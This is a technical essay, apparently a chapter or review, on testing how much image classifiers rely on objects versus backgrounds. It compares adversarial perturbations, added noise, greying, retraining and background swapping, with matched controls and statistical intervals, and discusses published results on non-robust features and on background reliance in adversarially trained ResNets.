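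The search can also stall because the classifier is very confident. With two classes and a margin of M, the gradient of the usual loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by 1/(1 + e^M), apart from its sign. That factor is 0.06 at a margin of 2.7 but about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20, where ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. Dividing by the norm makes a tiny gradient longer, but it can't restore digits lost to rounding. Attacking the margin directly avoids this saturation, because the margin's gradient doesn't include the shrinking factor. Ilyas and colleagues also ran 1,000 steps with a loss of this kind and got the same 48.27%, which is good evidence that saturation wasn't protecting their network.

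Gradients can also be misleading when the classifier includes something like a rounding step or deliberate randomness. Researchers call these masked or obfuscated gradients, a term unrelated to the mask that marks a region. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested a network that compresses each image before classifying it. Accuracy was as high as 50% at an l2 size of 0.4 when the attack ignored the compression, but fell to 0% when the attack accounted for it. For a network that adds random noise at every layer, averaging the gradient over ten draws of the noise reduced accuracy by about 10% compared with an ordinary attack.

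An attack that uses no gradients can check whether the gradient search worked. Square Attack, for example, changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. To confine it to the water, the experimenter multiplies each proposed change by the mask. If Square Attack causes more errors than projected gradient descent at the same size, the gradient search has failed. Square Attack reduced the Top-GAP network's accuracy to 34.3%, so this comparison alone would have shown that the 20-step result was too optimistic. But a failed gradient-free attack proves little. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that one such attack, which follows the decision boundary, failed against the noisy network because the boundary kept moving.

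Feature tests also allow some checks that need no further attack:

- If a pattern on the water causes an error at some ε, an attack on the whole photograph must succeed at that ε too, because it could use the same pattern.
- The error rate can't fall as ε rises.
- If random noise on the water causes an error, an optimised perturbation with a limit equal to the noise's measured size must be able to cause one.

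Any violation means the search missed something. These checks matter more in a feature test than in security, where a weak attack only makes a network look safer than it is. If the attack in a feature test is weak in only one region, the experimenter may mistake the resulting difference between regions for a difference in how much the network relies on each region.

### Evidence added to a region

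Suppose the search finds a pattern on the water that changes the answer from "drake" to "goose". In the original photograph, the logits were 9.1 for "drake" and 6.4 for "goose". In the perturbed one, they are 9.1 and 9.2. The pattern has added evidence for "goose" without removing any for "drake", and it could do this even if the classifier had recognised the drake entirely from its head.

The attack only needs to reduce the difference between the drake logit and another class's logit, and it does so by changing whichever is easier to change. The result therefore depends partly on how other classes respond to the region, while the experimenter wants to know whether the classifier uses water to recognise drakes.

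Recording the two logits separately helps only partly. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a network can lower its confidence in "drake" by raising every other logit rather than lowering the "drake" logit. Subtracting the average logit before comparing removes this ambiguity, although it is only a convention. Even then, the "drake" logit may fall because the pattern added evidence against drakes that no real pond contains, rather than because it erased anything from the pond.

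### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Optimised perturbations can reveal something about what a classifier relies on, because some of them change evidence that it uses on ordinary photographs but that people can't see.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct class. It is non-robust if a small perturbation can remove or reverse the correlation. To find out whether useful, non-robust features really exist in photographs, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

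1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Use 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make an ordinary network classify the image as a cat, within an l2 size of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. This is an average change of about 2/255 per pixel value, and the image still looks like a dog.
3. Label the image "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on images made in this way, and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

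In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so that everything visible in an image suggested the same wrong class. If the perturbations only exploited faults in the first network, the second network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. The table shows the second network's accuracy on ordinary test photographs. The last column comes from a replication by Crawford and colleagues, who also tried a different kind of perturbation, explained below.

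| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet | CIFAR-10, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Perturbations that don't transfer, random class | – | – | 11.3% |
| Perturbations that don't transfer, next class | – | – | 7.8% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, because random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine types of animal, and 118 of those classes are dogs. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 is the most striking result, since a network that had learned from the visible content of those images would have done worse than guessing.

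A successful perturbation of the water may therefore have disturbed a feature that predicts "drake" in ordinary photographs, but a person might not describe that feature as water. It could be a faint texture that is common in photographs of ducks.

### Objections to the relabelled dataset

In one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some perturbations exploit mere faults. His method pushes one network towards the new class while keeping a group of identically trained networks on the original answer. These perturbations fool the first network but don't transfer to the others, and training a new network on them doesn't teach it to classify ordinary images. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, accuracy after such training was close to guessing (last two rows of the table). Ilyas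 and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist, and claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned how much of the accuracy comes from features that people can't see. A perturbation towards "cat" might include a faint trace of an ordinary cat, which a new network could learn from. He found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy when the new class was random. The objection is weaker for the version that uses the next class, because the visible features there point to the wrong answer and would outweigh a faint trace.

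Another objection is to the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a feature can meet it by combining a robust, useful part with a fragile part that carries no information. Suppose a network adds up a duck's outline and the pixels of a grey strip that is the same in every photograph. The sum predicts the class, and a small change to the strip can reverse the prediction, so the sum counts as useful and non-robust even though all the information is in the outline. Ilyas and colleagues reply that their experiment rules this out as the explanation for their results, because a network couldn't learn to recognise real cats from perturbations of the useless part. That seems right for their datasets as a whole, but it doesn't show which kind of feature a particular perturbation of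 the water has changed.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) treated the replies as refinements of their account. The disagreement left the practical question of how to tell the two kinds of perturbation apart.

### Checking a perturbation on retrained copies

Crawford and colleagues proposed a measure of how well perturbations transfer between networks. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after each successful perturbation. A score of 1 means the copies' average output changed as much as it typically differs between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means it hardly changed, which Crawford and colleagues take as a sign of an "adversarial bug" in the one network attacked.

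On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of the perturbations that fooled an ordinary network at an l-infinity limit of 3/255 scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share fell from 42.8% at 5/255 to 3.5% at 32/255. Larger perturbations therefore mostly changed features that all the copies had learned, while many of the smallest ones exploited a quirk of one network.

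The smallest successful size is the obvious result to report from a gradient test, but it is also the result most likely to reflect a quirk of the classifier tested, so the experimenter should also report the share of successful perturbations that fool retrained copies. If training copies takes too much computation, the experimenter can instead flip, crop, slightly rotate and recolour the perturbed image and check whether it keeps its intended label, as long as the classifier saw such changes in training. When Crawford and colleagues did this, ordinary perturbations kept their intended label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations designed not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the original class 85.7% of the time.

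Failure to transfer doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the feature. If one network learned to recognise drakes from water and its copies learned to use the bird, patterns on the water might fool only the first network. These patterns would be classed as bugs, even though the first network's accuracy depended on water. Crawford and colleagues note that the method assumes copies learn much the same features and may fail where training runs give very different results.

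### Features that people can recognise

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion from Ilyas and colleagues. They argue that perturbations contain shapes people can recognise, such as a shark's outline, but that noise from each network hides them. To remove the noise, they averaged 2,700 perturbations for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph.

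People who saw the averaged perturbations without the photographs picked the original class from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This figure is for one attack method and excludes the best and worst participant in each group. The researchers didn't test people on perturbations from a single network, but a VGG-16 network identified only 5.5% of those, compared with 56% of the averaged ones.

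Menn and colleagues describe two effects of adversarial perturbations. In the masking effect, the perturbation looks like a negative of something in the photograph and reduces its contrast. This is common when the attack accepts any wrong answer. In the generation effect, the perturbation adds parts of another class, which is more common when the attack aims at a chosen class. For example, a perturbation that pushed a photograph of a hen towards the class "cock" enlarged and reddened the hen's crest. Attacks that don't use gradients, including Square Attack, also produced negatives of the original object once the researchers averaged enough perturbations.

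An untargeted attack suits a feature test better, since it is more likely to weaken features already in the image. If the pattern on the water looks like a negative of the ripples, that is some evidence that the classifier uses ripples. However, averaging over 270 networks shows what they have in common, and may cancel out the peculiarity of one classifier that an experimenter is looking for. The evidence for the generation effect is also weaker. Menn and colleagues chose pairs of similar classes because perturbations between very different ones, such as a car and a snake, tended to cancel out.

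The two studies are largely compatible. Ilyas and colleagues show that perturbations too faint for people to notice carry information about the class, and Menn and colleagues show that some of this information has a recognisable shape once the noise is removed. Menn and colleagues suggest that such shapes partly explain the relabelled dataset, a suggestion close to Goh's point about faint traces.

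### Attacks on the foreground and the background

Few studies have attacked an object and its background separately, and they chose sizes in very different ways.

Tong and colleagues wanted to make attacks less suspicious by putting most of the change where people rarely look. Their dual-perturbation attack allowed an l2 size of 2 on the foreground and 20 on the background. On photographs of ten ImageNet classes, it reduced accuracy to below 10% for a network they had adversarially trained at a size of 2 over the whole image. This shows that training against small perturbations gives little protection from a large background perturbation, but it doesn't show that the network relies on backgrounds. The foreground tended to cover 50 to 60% of the image, so the average change per pixel value was about 2/255 there and about 20/255 in the background. The attack also changed both regions at once,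 and parts of the object could count as background because the foreground masks came from predictions of where people look.

The same algorithm would make a reasonable feature test if one limit were zero and the other stayed the same as each region was tested in turn.

Nieradzik and colleagues compared regions to study reliance. Their Top-GAP method makes a network average only the highest values in its final map of the image, to reduce its use of the background. In photographs of birds, they changed every pixel value in either the bird or the background by 1/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign. Their "attack distance" is the error rate when the bird is changed minus the error rate when the background is changed.

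| Network | Attack distance, ordinary | Attack distance, Top-GAP |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.022 | 0.065 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | 0.078 | 0.132 |

Nieradzik and colleagues report no correction for area, so the small values for ordinary networks don't support their conclusion that these networks concentrate on all pixels equally. If the bird fills a quarter of the photograph, the perturbation has an l2 size of about 0.76 on the bird and 1.32 on the background. In a linear classifier, changing every value in a region by the same amount lowers the margin in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights there. With equal weights everywhere, the background attack would therefore have three times the effect. If the two attacks cause similar numbers of errors, the bird's pixels must each have considerably more weight than the background's.

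There may also be a ceiling effect, since the difference between attacks on the two regions has to be small if both cause errors in most photographs. The separate error rates would show whether this happened, but the results table gives only the difference. At the same limit of 1/255, a 40-step attack on the whole photograph reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy on these birds to between 0 and 3%. The increase with Top-GAP is more convincing than the low starting values, because both networks were tested on the same birds and masks. It also agrees with a test on birds with replaced backgrounds, where Top-GAP raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 46.8% to 52.0%.

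Menn and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of object and background. They split each averaged perturbation into an object part and a background part, and set every change to 0.02 in size. Four networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly on average. Adding only the object part reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack method, while adding only the background part reduced it to between 60.6% and 69.0%. The object covered 0.83 times the area of the background, so on a 224 by 224 image the l2 sizes would be about 5.2 for the object part and 5.7 for the background part. The object part lowered accuracy more despite being slightly smaller. However, Menn and colleagues optimised the perturbation for the whole image before splitting it, and an attack designed for the background alone might have lowered accuracy further.

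A simple calculation can correct for area. Let s be the smallest successful size for the whole photograph, with n pixel values, and s_S the smallest for a region with k of them. Then compute

(s_S / s) × √(k/n)

For a linear classifier, this ratio equals 1 if the region's share of the squared weight matches its share of the image area, and is less than 1 if its share of the squared weight is larger. In the earlier example with weight norms of 1 and 1.5, the ratio is 0.90 for the foreground and 1.04 for the background. For a deep network, the ratio is a rough guide, and a matched control elsewhere in the same photographs is safer.

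Few papers so far seem to test reliance with a gradient attack on a single region. Several others test it by changing the region in other ways. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares images that have the same foreground but backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) fills the object with Gaussian noise and measures how confident a network remains from the background alone. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) finds that a classifier built on an image generator is more sensitive to the background than to the object. It calls some of its conditions adversarial, but these change colour and texture rather than add optimised patterns.

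*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) reports the l2 norm of the classifier's gradient separately for the subject of an image and its surroundings, but only to describe where the gradient falls. This caution is sensible because a large gradient shows that the classifier is sensitive to changes in a region, not that it relies on that region.

### Choosing between noise and an optimised perturbation

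Noise is better for measuring how much accuracy a classifier typically loses as fine detail disappears from a region. An optimised perturbation is better for finding the worst case and for testing directions that noise rarely hits, such as a slight blue tint over the whole pond. Once the masks exist, running both tests takes little extra work and is more informative than running either alone.

If the classifier is more sensitive to the water than to an equal area of sky in both tests, it probably responds to something about the water. Replacing the water is then a useful way to test whether accuracy depends on it.

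When only the gradient test finds an effect, the classifier may use an average over many pixels, as in the example of the 10,000 blue values, or the attack may have found a quirk. A smooth tint that also fools retrained copies suggests that the classifier uses colour, while a fine speckle that stops working after a small crop suggests a quirk.

If noise has an effect but the gradient perturbation does not, this is usually because the noise was far larger, since most gradient tests stop at an l2 size of a few units. The classifier may have no errors close to the photograph, especially after adversarial training, but still fail when the region loses most of its detail. Noise could also produce this result by corrupting the image in general, so the matched control matters most here. To rule out a failed search, the experimenter can start the attack from a noisy copy that caused an error and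 try to shrink the perturbation.

The classifier may still rely on the region even if neither test finds an effect. It might recognise the pond from its broad shape and colour, which moderate noise leaves intact, and with a margin too large for a small ε to overcome.

Finally, the two tests may rank the water and the bird in opposite orders. Unequal areas alone can cause this, as in the earlier linear example, so the experimenter should compare the areas before looking for an explanation in the network.

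## Separating reliance on a feature from general corruption

Suppose noise on the water lowers accuracy on the duck photographs from 95% to 70%, while noise of the same l2 size on an equal area of sky lowers it to 85%. About 10 points of the 25-point drop would probably have occurred wherever the noise fell, so the other 15 are possible evidence that the classifier relies on water. Those 15 points may still have other causes, and a classifier that relies on water may show no drop.

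### Other explanations for a drop

| Possible cause | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| General fragility: the classifier tolerates little noise anywhere | Noise on control regions, or on the whole image, does similar damage |
| Unfamiliar input: the training photographs contained nothing like the perturbed region | Many errors go to classes unrelated to the picture, and the drop changes a lot with the type of perturbation |
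| Unequal area or size | The difference between regions shrinks or reverses once area and measured l2 size match |
| Mask spill: the mask covers part of another feature | Shrinking the mask by a few pixels removes much of the drop |
| New evidence: the perturbed region resembles another class | Errors concentrate in one or two classes |

The experimenter should record the classifier's wrong answers as well as its accuracy. If adding noise to the water changes the answer from "drake" to various other birds, the classifier may have lost information that it used to tell birds apart. If the answer changes to "jigsaw puzzle", the classifier is more likely to be reacting to the noise itself.

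A mask that fits an object exactly can still help a classifier identify it, because the outline shows the object's shape. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, blacked out the objects in ImageNet-9, their set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. A ResNet-50 classified 55.8% of the pictures correctly when the black area followed the object's outline and 34.0% when a black rectangle covered the object. Guessing would score 11.1%. The rectangle also hides more of the background, so the outline may not account for the whole difference. Even with the rectangle, a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds classified about 23% of the pictures correctly, apparently because the rectangle's size hinted at the object's size.

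### Controls and the excess drop

An experimenter can make a control region by sliding or mirroring the water's mask to a part of the photograph that contains neither the water nor the duck. The control then has the same shape and area, and adjusting σ makes the measured l2 size match too. Sky is an imperfect control for water because it is smoother and may also help to identify ducks. Using several control regions per photograph shows how much the result depends on which region is chosen. If the water fills more than half of the picture, no control of equal area fits beside it, and the experimenter has to use the replacement methods described below.

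Adding noise to the whole image gives a baseline for how fragile a classifier is in general, which is most useful for comparing classifiers. It can't replace the matched control, because spreading the same l2 size over a larger area makes the noise fainter. At equal σ, whole-image noise should normally do at least as much damage as noise on the water alone. If it does less, the classifier may be reacting to the border between the noisy and clean areas.

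When the experimenter adds noise to the duck itself, they also need to check that people can still name the object. If volunteers no longer see a duck, the noise has destroyed the evidence that any sensible method would use, and the experimenter learns little about this classifier from the drop in accuracy. A practical rule is to increase the noise only as long as people do about as well as on the original photographs.

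The excess drop is then

(clean − feature) − (clean − control) = control − feature

With accuracies of 95%, 70% and 85%, this is 25 − 10 = 15 points. Clean accuracy cancels out, so it adds nothing to the uncertainty. If the experimenter uses N different photographs in each condition, the 95% interval is roughly

± 1.96 √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/N)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies under noise. With 400 photographs per condition this is about 6 points, so the true excess is probably between 9 and 21. With 65, the number that Singla and Feizi used for each feature, it is about 14 points, and the excess could be anywhere from 1 to 29.

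It is better to use the same photographs in both conditions and compare the results for each photograph. The table shows one way 400 photographs could produce the same accuracies.

| | Right with noise on the sky | Wrong with noise on the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Right with noise on the water | 268 | 12 |
| Wrong with noise on the water | 72 | 48 |

Only the 72 and the 12 affect the excess, which is (72 − 12)/400, or 15 points. The other 316 photographs were easy or hard in both conditions, and comparing each with itself removes that variation. The 95% interval becomes

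± 1.96 √((0.18 + 0.03 − 0.15²)/400)

which is about 4.2 points. Without pairing, the experimenter would need about 720 photographs per condition to do as well. Pairing also prevents a difference in difficulty between two sets of photographs from looking like a difference between features. If each photograph gets several noise draws, the experimenter should average them before comparing.

Subtracting the control drop assumes that general damage and damage specific to the water are additive. This assumption fails when accuracy is close to its minimum. If noise on the sky lowers accuracy to 20%, noise on the water can't bring it much lower. Comparing average margins as well as accuracies helps, because a margin can keep falling after the answer has become wrong.

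### When either feature is enough

A drop in accuracy can also understate how much a classifier relies on a feature. Suppose the duck's green head adds 4 to the margin for "drake", the water adds 3, and everything else adds up to −2, for a margin of 5. Neutralising the water leaves 2 and neutralising the head leaves 1, so the classifier is still right in both cases. Neutralising both leaves −2, and the classifier mislabels the duck. An experimenter who tested one feature at a time and recorded only accuracy would conclude that neither mattered.

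The remedy is to perturb the two features separately and then together. Suppose clean accuracy is 95%, and it falls to 94% after replacing the water, 92% after replacing the head and 50% after replacing both. The joint loss is 45 points, far more than the separate losses of 1 and 3. Part of the joint loss could come from general corruption, which may grow faster than the damaged area, so the joint test needs its own control. If changing two control regions of the same total area lowers accuracy to 87%, the two features still account for the other 37 points. Replacement suits this test better than noise, which may leave both features' contributions largely intact.

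Redundancy could explain an odd result from RIVAL10, a dataset in which workers outlined parts such as beaks and wheels. Moayeri and colleagues painted these parts grey, one at a time. For most combinations of network and part, accuracy fell by less than 1%, and the largest average drop for any type of network was roughly 3.5%. They interpret this as a sign that parts people find informative are not very important to classifiers. However, they also report that a linear classifier given only a yes or no for each of 18 attributes, including these parts, identified the class 93.3% of the time. Because the attributes overlap so much in the information they provide, a network can probably still recognize a bird by its wings when the beak is grey. Greying the beak and the wings together would help to decide between the two interpretations.

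Whether such a network "relies on" beaks is partly a matter of definition. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't depend on the beak alone, but it might depend on the beak when a branch hides the wings.

### Blacking out, greying and dropping regions

Moderate noise leaves the pond recognisable, so experimenters who want to remove its information often paint it black or grey. Painting need not produce a larger l2 change than noise. If a region's pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, painting it mid-grey changes them by a root mean square of 0.25, the same as noise at σ = 0.25 before clipping, but the paint erases everything inside the outline.

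A classifier may treat the blank area as an object. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and progressively blacked out the patches. A ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", regardless of what the photograph showed. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the changed predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

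The bias can hide the region's effect. Jain and colleagues used a common explanation method, LIME, to rank patches by their importance to the ResNet-50. Blacking out the top-ranked patches changed the network's answers about as often as blacking out random ones. A matched control would have revealed the problem, because removing the control would have caused as large a drop as removing the feature.

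Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but it also removes less information, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise photographs that they had blurred all over. The bias was weaker with very large patches, so it may be somewhat less of a concern for someone who greys out one continuous region, such as a pond, instead of scattered squares.

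Vision transformers allow a cleaner method. The network turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and it can process an incomplete set of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the unwanted patches without replacing them. The transformer mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. Blacking out pixels harmed the transformer more than deleting tokens did, but less than it harmed the ResNet. Deleting tokens doesn't work for convolutional networks, which need a complete image, and it can only remove whole patches.

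These results make another RIVAL10 experiment harder to interpret. Moayeri and colleagues greyed out the entire background and found that adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, lost the most accuracy, while transformers did well. This ranking agrees with the noise test. But Jain and colleagues found that blank patches caused a similar bias in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so some of the drop may be a reaction to large areas of grey. In many photographs, the background is also too large for a control that greys out an equal area elsewhere.

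Moayeri and colleagues then trained a new final layer for each network on the greyed pictures. Only the transformers regained high accuracy. If the ResNets' only problem had been that their original final layers misclassified unfamiliar features, the new layers should have fixed it. So either the ResNets' earlier layers extract too little information from the object itself, or the grey around the object interferes with that extraction. The experiment can't show which.

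### What retraining tests

Another way to deal with unfamiliar pictures is to train on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In one experiment, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new ResNet-50s trained from scratch on the altered ones reached 63.53% on average. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed mostly because they looked unfamiliar.

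This is a strong reason not to attribute a drop in accuracy to lost information, but a retrained network can't show what the original one relied on. Suppose a classifier recognises drakes entirely from water. If the experimenter removes the water from every training photograph, a new network will learn to recognise the bird, and accuracy may hardly change, even though the original classifier relied on water. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the original, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information has been removed.

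A test by Hooker and colleagues on artificial data shows the difference. Each case had 16 variables, all affected by a strong random disturbance, but only four carried information about the class. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed the 12 uninformative variables. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began to remove the other four. The original model's accuracy did depend on the 12 variables, though Hooker and colleagues treat the result without retraining as misleading. A least-squares fit gives those variables weight because they reveal the disturbance, which helps the model subtract it from the informative four. The retrained models could do the subtraction using the four informative variables alone, so both results are correct, but for different models.

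Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, also object to the usual framing of the problem. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model. They are concerned instead that a model's response to an unfamiliar input depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, while people expect a test of importance to show what the model learned from its data.

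Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. An experimenter measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the network didn't learn how to respond to it, yet every importance score depends on that response. They experimented only on text classifiers, but the argument applies equally to an image in which a pond is filled with Gaussian noise. Training several copies of an image classifier from different starting weights would show how much of the excess drop is due to chance.

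They solve this by including inputs with missing parts in the original training, so that the model being tested is the same one that is used. Each training batch contained a second copy of every text with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The method can't help with a classifier that has already been trained. With images, it may also teach a network to tolerate missing or noisy regions without changing what the network relies on in complete pictures. Singla and colleagues' training on noise has the same problem.

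ROAR has further problems as a way to compare explanation methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in its scores.

Retraining does show whether a feature carries enough information to be worth relying on. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-9 pictures in which strips of background covered the object. This network classified 49.1% of the original photographs correctly. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got only 17.8% of the background-only pictures right. Backgrounds therefore contain much more information about the class than the ordinary network could use when it saw nothing else.

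### Replacing the background

Replacing an image's background tests whether a network relies on it without changing the network or leaving part of the image blank. Xiao and colleagues cut the object out of each ImageNet-9 test photograph and pasted it onto a background from another photograph, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions have rough edges and traces of the old background, but only the same-class version reliably has a background that matches the object's class. The difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, estimates how much the network depends on class information in the background.

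| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-9, enlarged | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| ImageNet-9 | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 |
| ImageNet-9 with random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 |

The top two networks show why the same-class control matters. Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of both by about 20 points, so without the control they would have seemed equally dependent on backgrounds. But the network trained on ImageNet lost 13.9 of those points even when the new background suited the class, while the other lost only 6.4. With 4,050 test photographs, the sampling error of a 6.0-point gap is roughly 2 points, even without pairing.

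The bottom row is a useful check on the method. That network was trained on images whose backgrounds carried no information about the class, so using the backgrounds would not have helped it classify the objects, and its gap is practically zero.

The control may be too strict for networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 finer classes. ImageNet-9 groups ducks and ostriches together as birds, so a duck on dry grassland can count as having a same-class background. If the network relies on water to recognize ducks, the resulting error is part of the 13.9 points that the gap leaves out. The 6.0-point gap measures only reliance on background information that separates the nine broad classes, so reliance on backgrounds in general could be higher.

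Another of Xiao and colleagues' figures errs in the opposite direction, overstating reliance on the background. They report that the network trained on ordinary ImageNet-9 needs the background to classify about 35% of the test photographs correctly, meaning that it got them right originally and wrong with a random background. But its accuracy fell by 12 points even when the new background came from the same class, so damage from cutting and pasting probably accounts for a sizeable part of the 35%.

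Replacement can also introduce new evidence. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. Like a successful gradient test, this result is evidence of worst-case vulnerability rather than of reliance on the background.

### Do the methods agree about adversarial training?

The noise tests suggested that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to backgrounds, although reduced use of fine detail could also explain the result. Swapping backgrounds tests this alternative, because the object keeps its fine detail in both versions.

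Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) ran this comparison in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* on 20 adversarially trained ResNets. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 at five perturbation limits under the l2 norm and five under the l-infinity norm. They also compared these models with ordinary versions.

They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. The Waterbirds gap is the accuracy on matching pictures minus the accuracy on mismatched ones.

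| Test | l2-trained networks with a larger gap than the ordinary network | l-infinity-trained networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The gaps in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds mostly grew with the perturbation limit used in training. The ResNet-50 trained at an l2 limit of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when same-class backgrounds were replaced with random ones, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. By the same calculation, Xiao and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 lost 7.3%, so the two ordinary networks differ much less from each other than the first does from the network trained at a limit of 5.

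Lower overall accuracy is another plausible explanation for the l2 networks' larger background gaps. The ResNet-50 trained at an l2 limit of 5 scores only 56.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one, and Xiao and colleagues found that less accurate networks tend to have larger gaps. A small MobileNet that scored 67.9% on ImageNet, for instance, had a gap of 13.6. The l-infinity networks are a useful control because they lose about as much accuracy as the l2 networks (the ResNet-50 trained at the largest limit scores 54.5%), yet only about half of them have larger gaps than the ordinary networks. Lost accuracy alone therefore can't easily explain the results for l2 training.

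Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi offer a theory that predicts this difference between the norms. For linear regression, they show that adversarial training penalises the size of the weights, which for l2 attacks is measured by their l2 norm. If the water always takes the same value as the bird, a model can use either one or both. A weight of 1 on the bird alone gives a norm of 1. Weights of 0.5 on each make the same predictions with a norm of 0.71, so the same attack does 29% less damage.

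The damage from an l-infinity attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so splitting the weight doesn't reduce it. Relying on the spurious feature would reduce the damage if that feature varied on a larger scale. If the water's value were always three times the bird's, a weight of 1/3 on the water alone would make the same predictions, and the attack would do only a third of the damage.

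The theory assumes a linear model in which core and spurious features occupy separate inputs, so it offers an explanation of the pattern but doesn't prove that deep networks behave this way. An experiment on CIFAR-10 gives it some support. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tinted most pictures of five classes red and most pictures of the other five green. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate an ordinarily trained network was under attack, as long as the test pictures kept the tint. A small attack can't remove the tint, because raising one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.25 is a change of l2 size 8 before clipping.

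Results on natural photographs support the same conclusion. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi compared accuracy on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other damage to whole photographs, with accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings and from unusual angles. Relative to their ordinary accuracy, adversarially trained networks did about as well as normally trained ones on ImageNet-C but worse on ObjectNet. If the adversarially trained networks were fragile in general, they would have done worse on ImageNet-C too. The ObjectNet result is weaker evidence about backgrounds than the swapped-background result, because the angle and rotation of the objects also changed.

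The combined evidence supports the noise-test finding for ResNets adversarially trained under the l2 norm. Noise, grey paint, swapped backgrounds and natural photographs damage pictures in different ways, but the effect is in the same direction for all four. The loss of fine detail is therefore unlikely to fully explain the noise results.

The evidence for the size of the effect is weaker. The ten networks were compared with only two ordinary ones, so they don't give ten independent confirmations. For Waterbirds, the researchers also trained a new final layer on pictures in which the background usually predicted the answer. That result shows how readily a new layer can use a network's features to rely on the background, which may differ from how the original ImageNet classifier used them.

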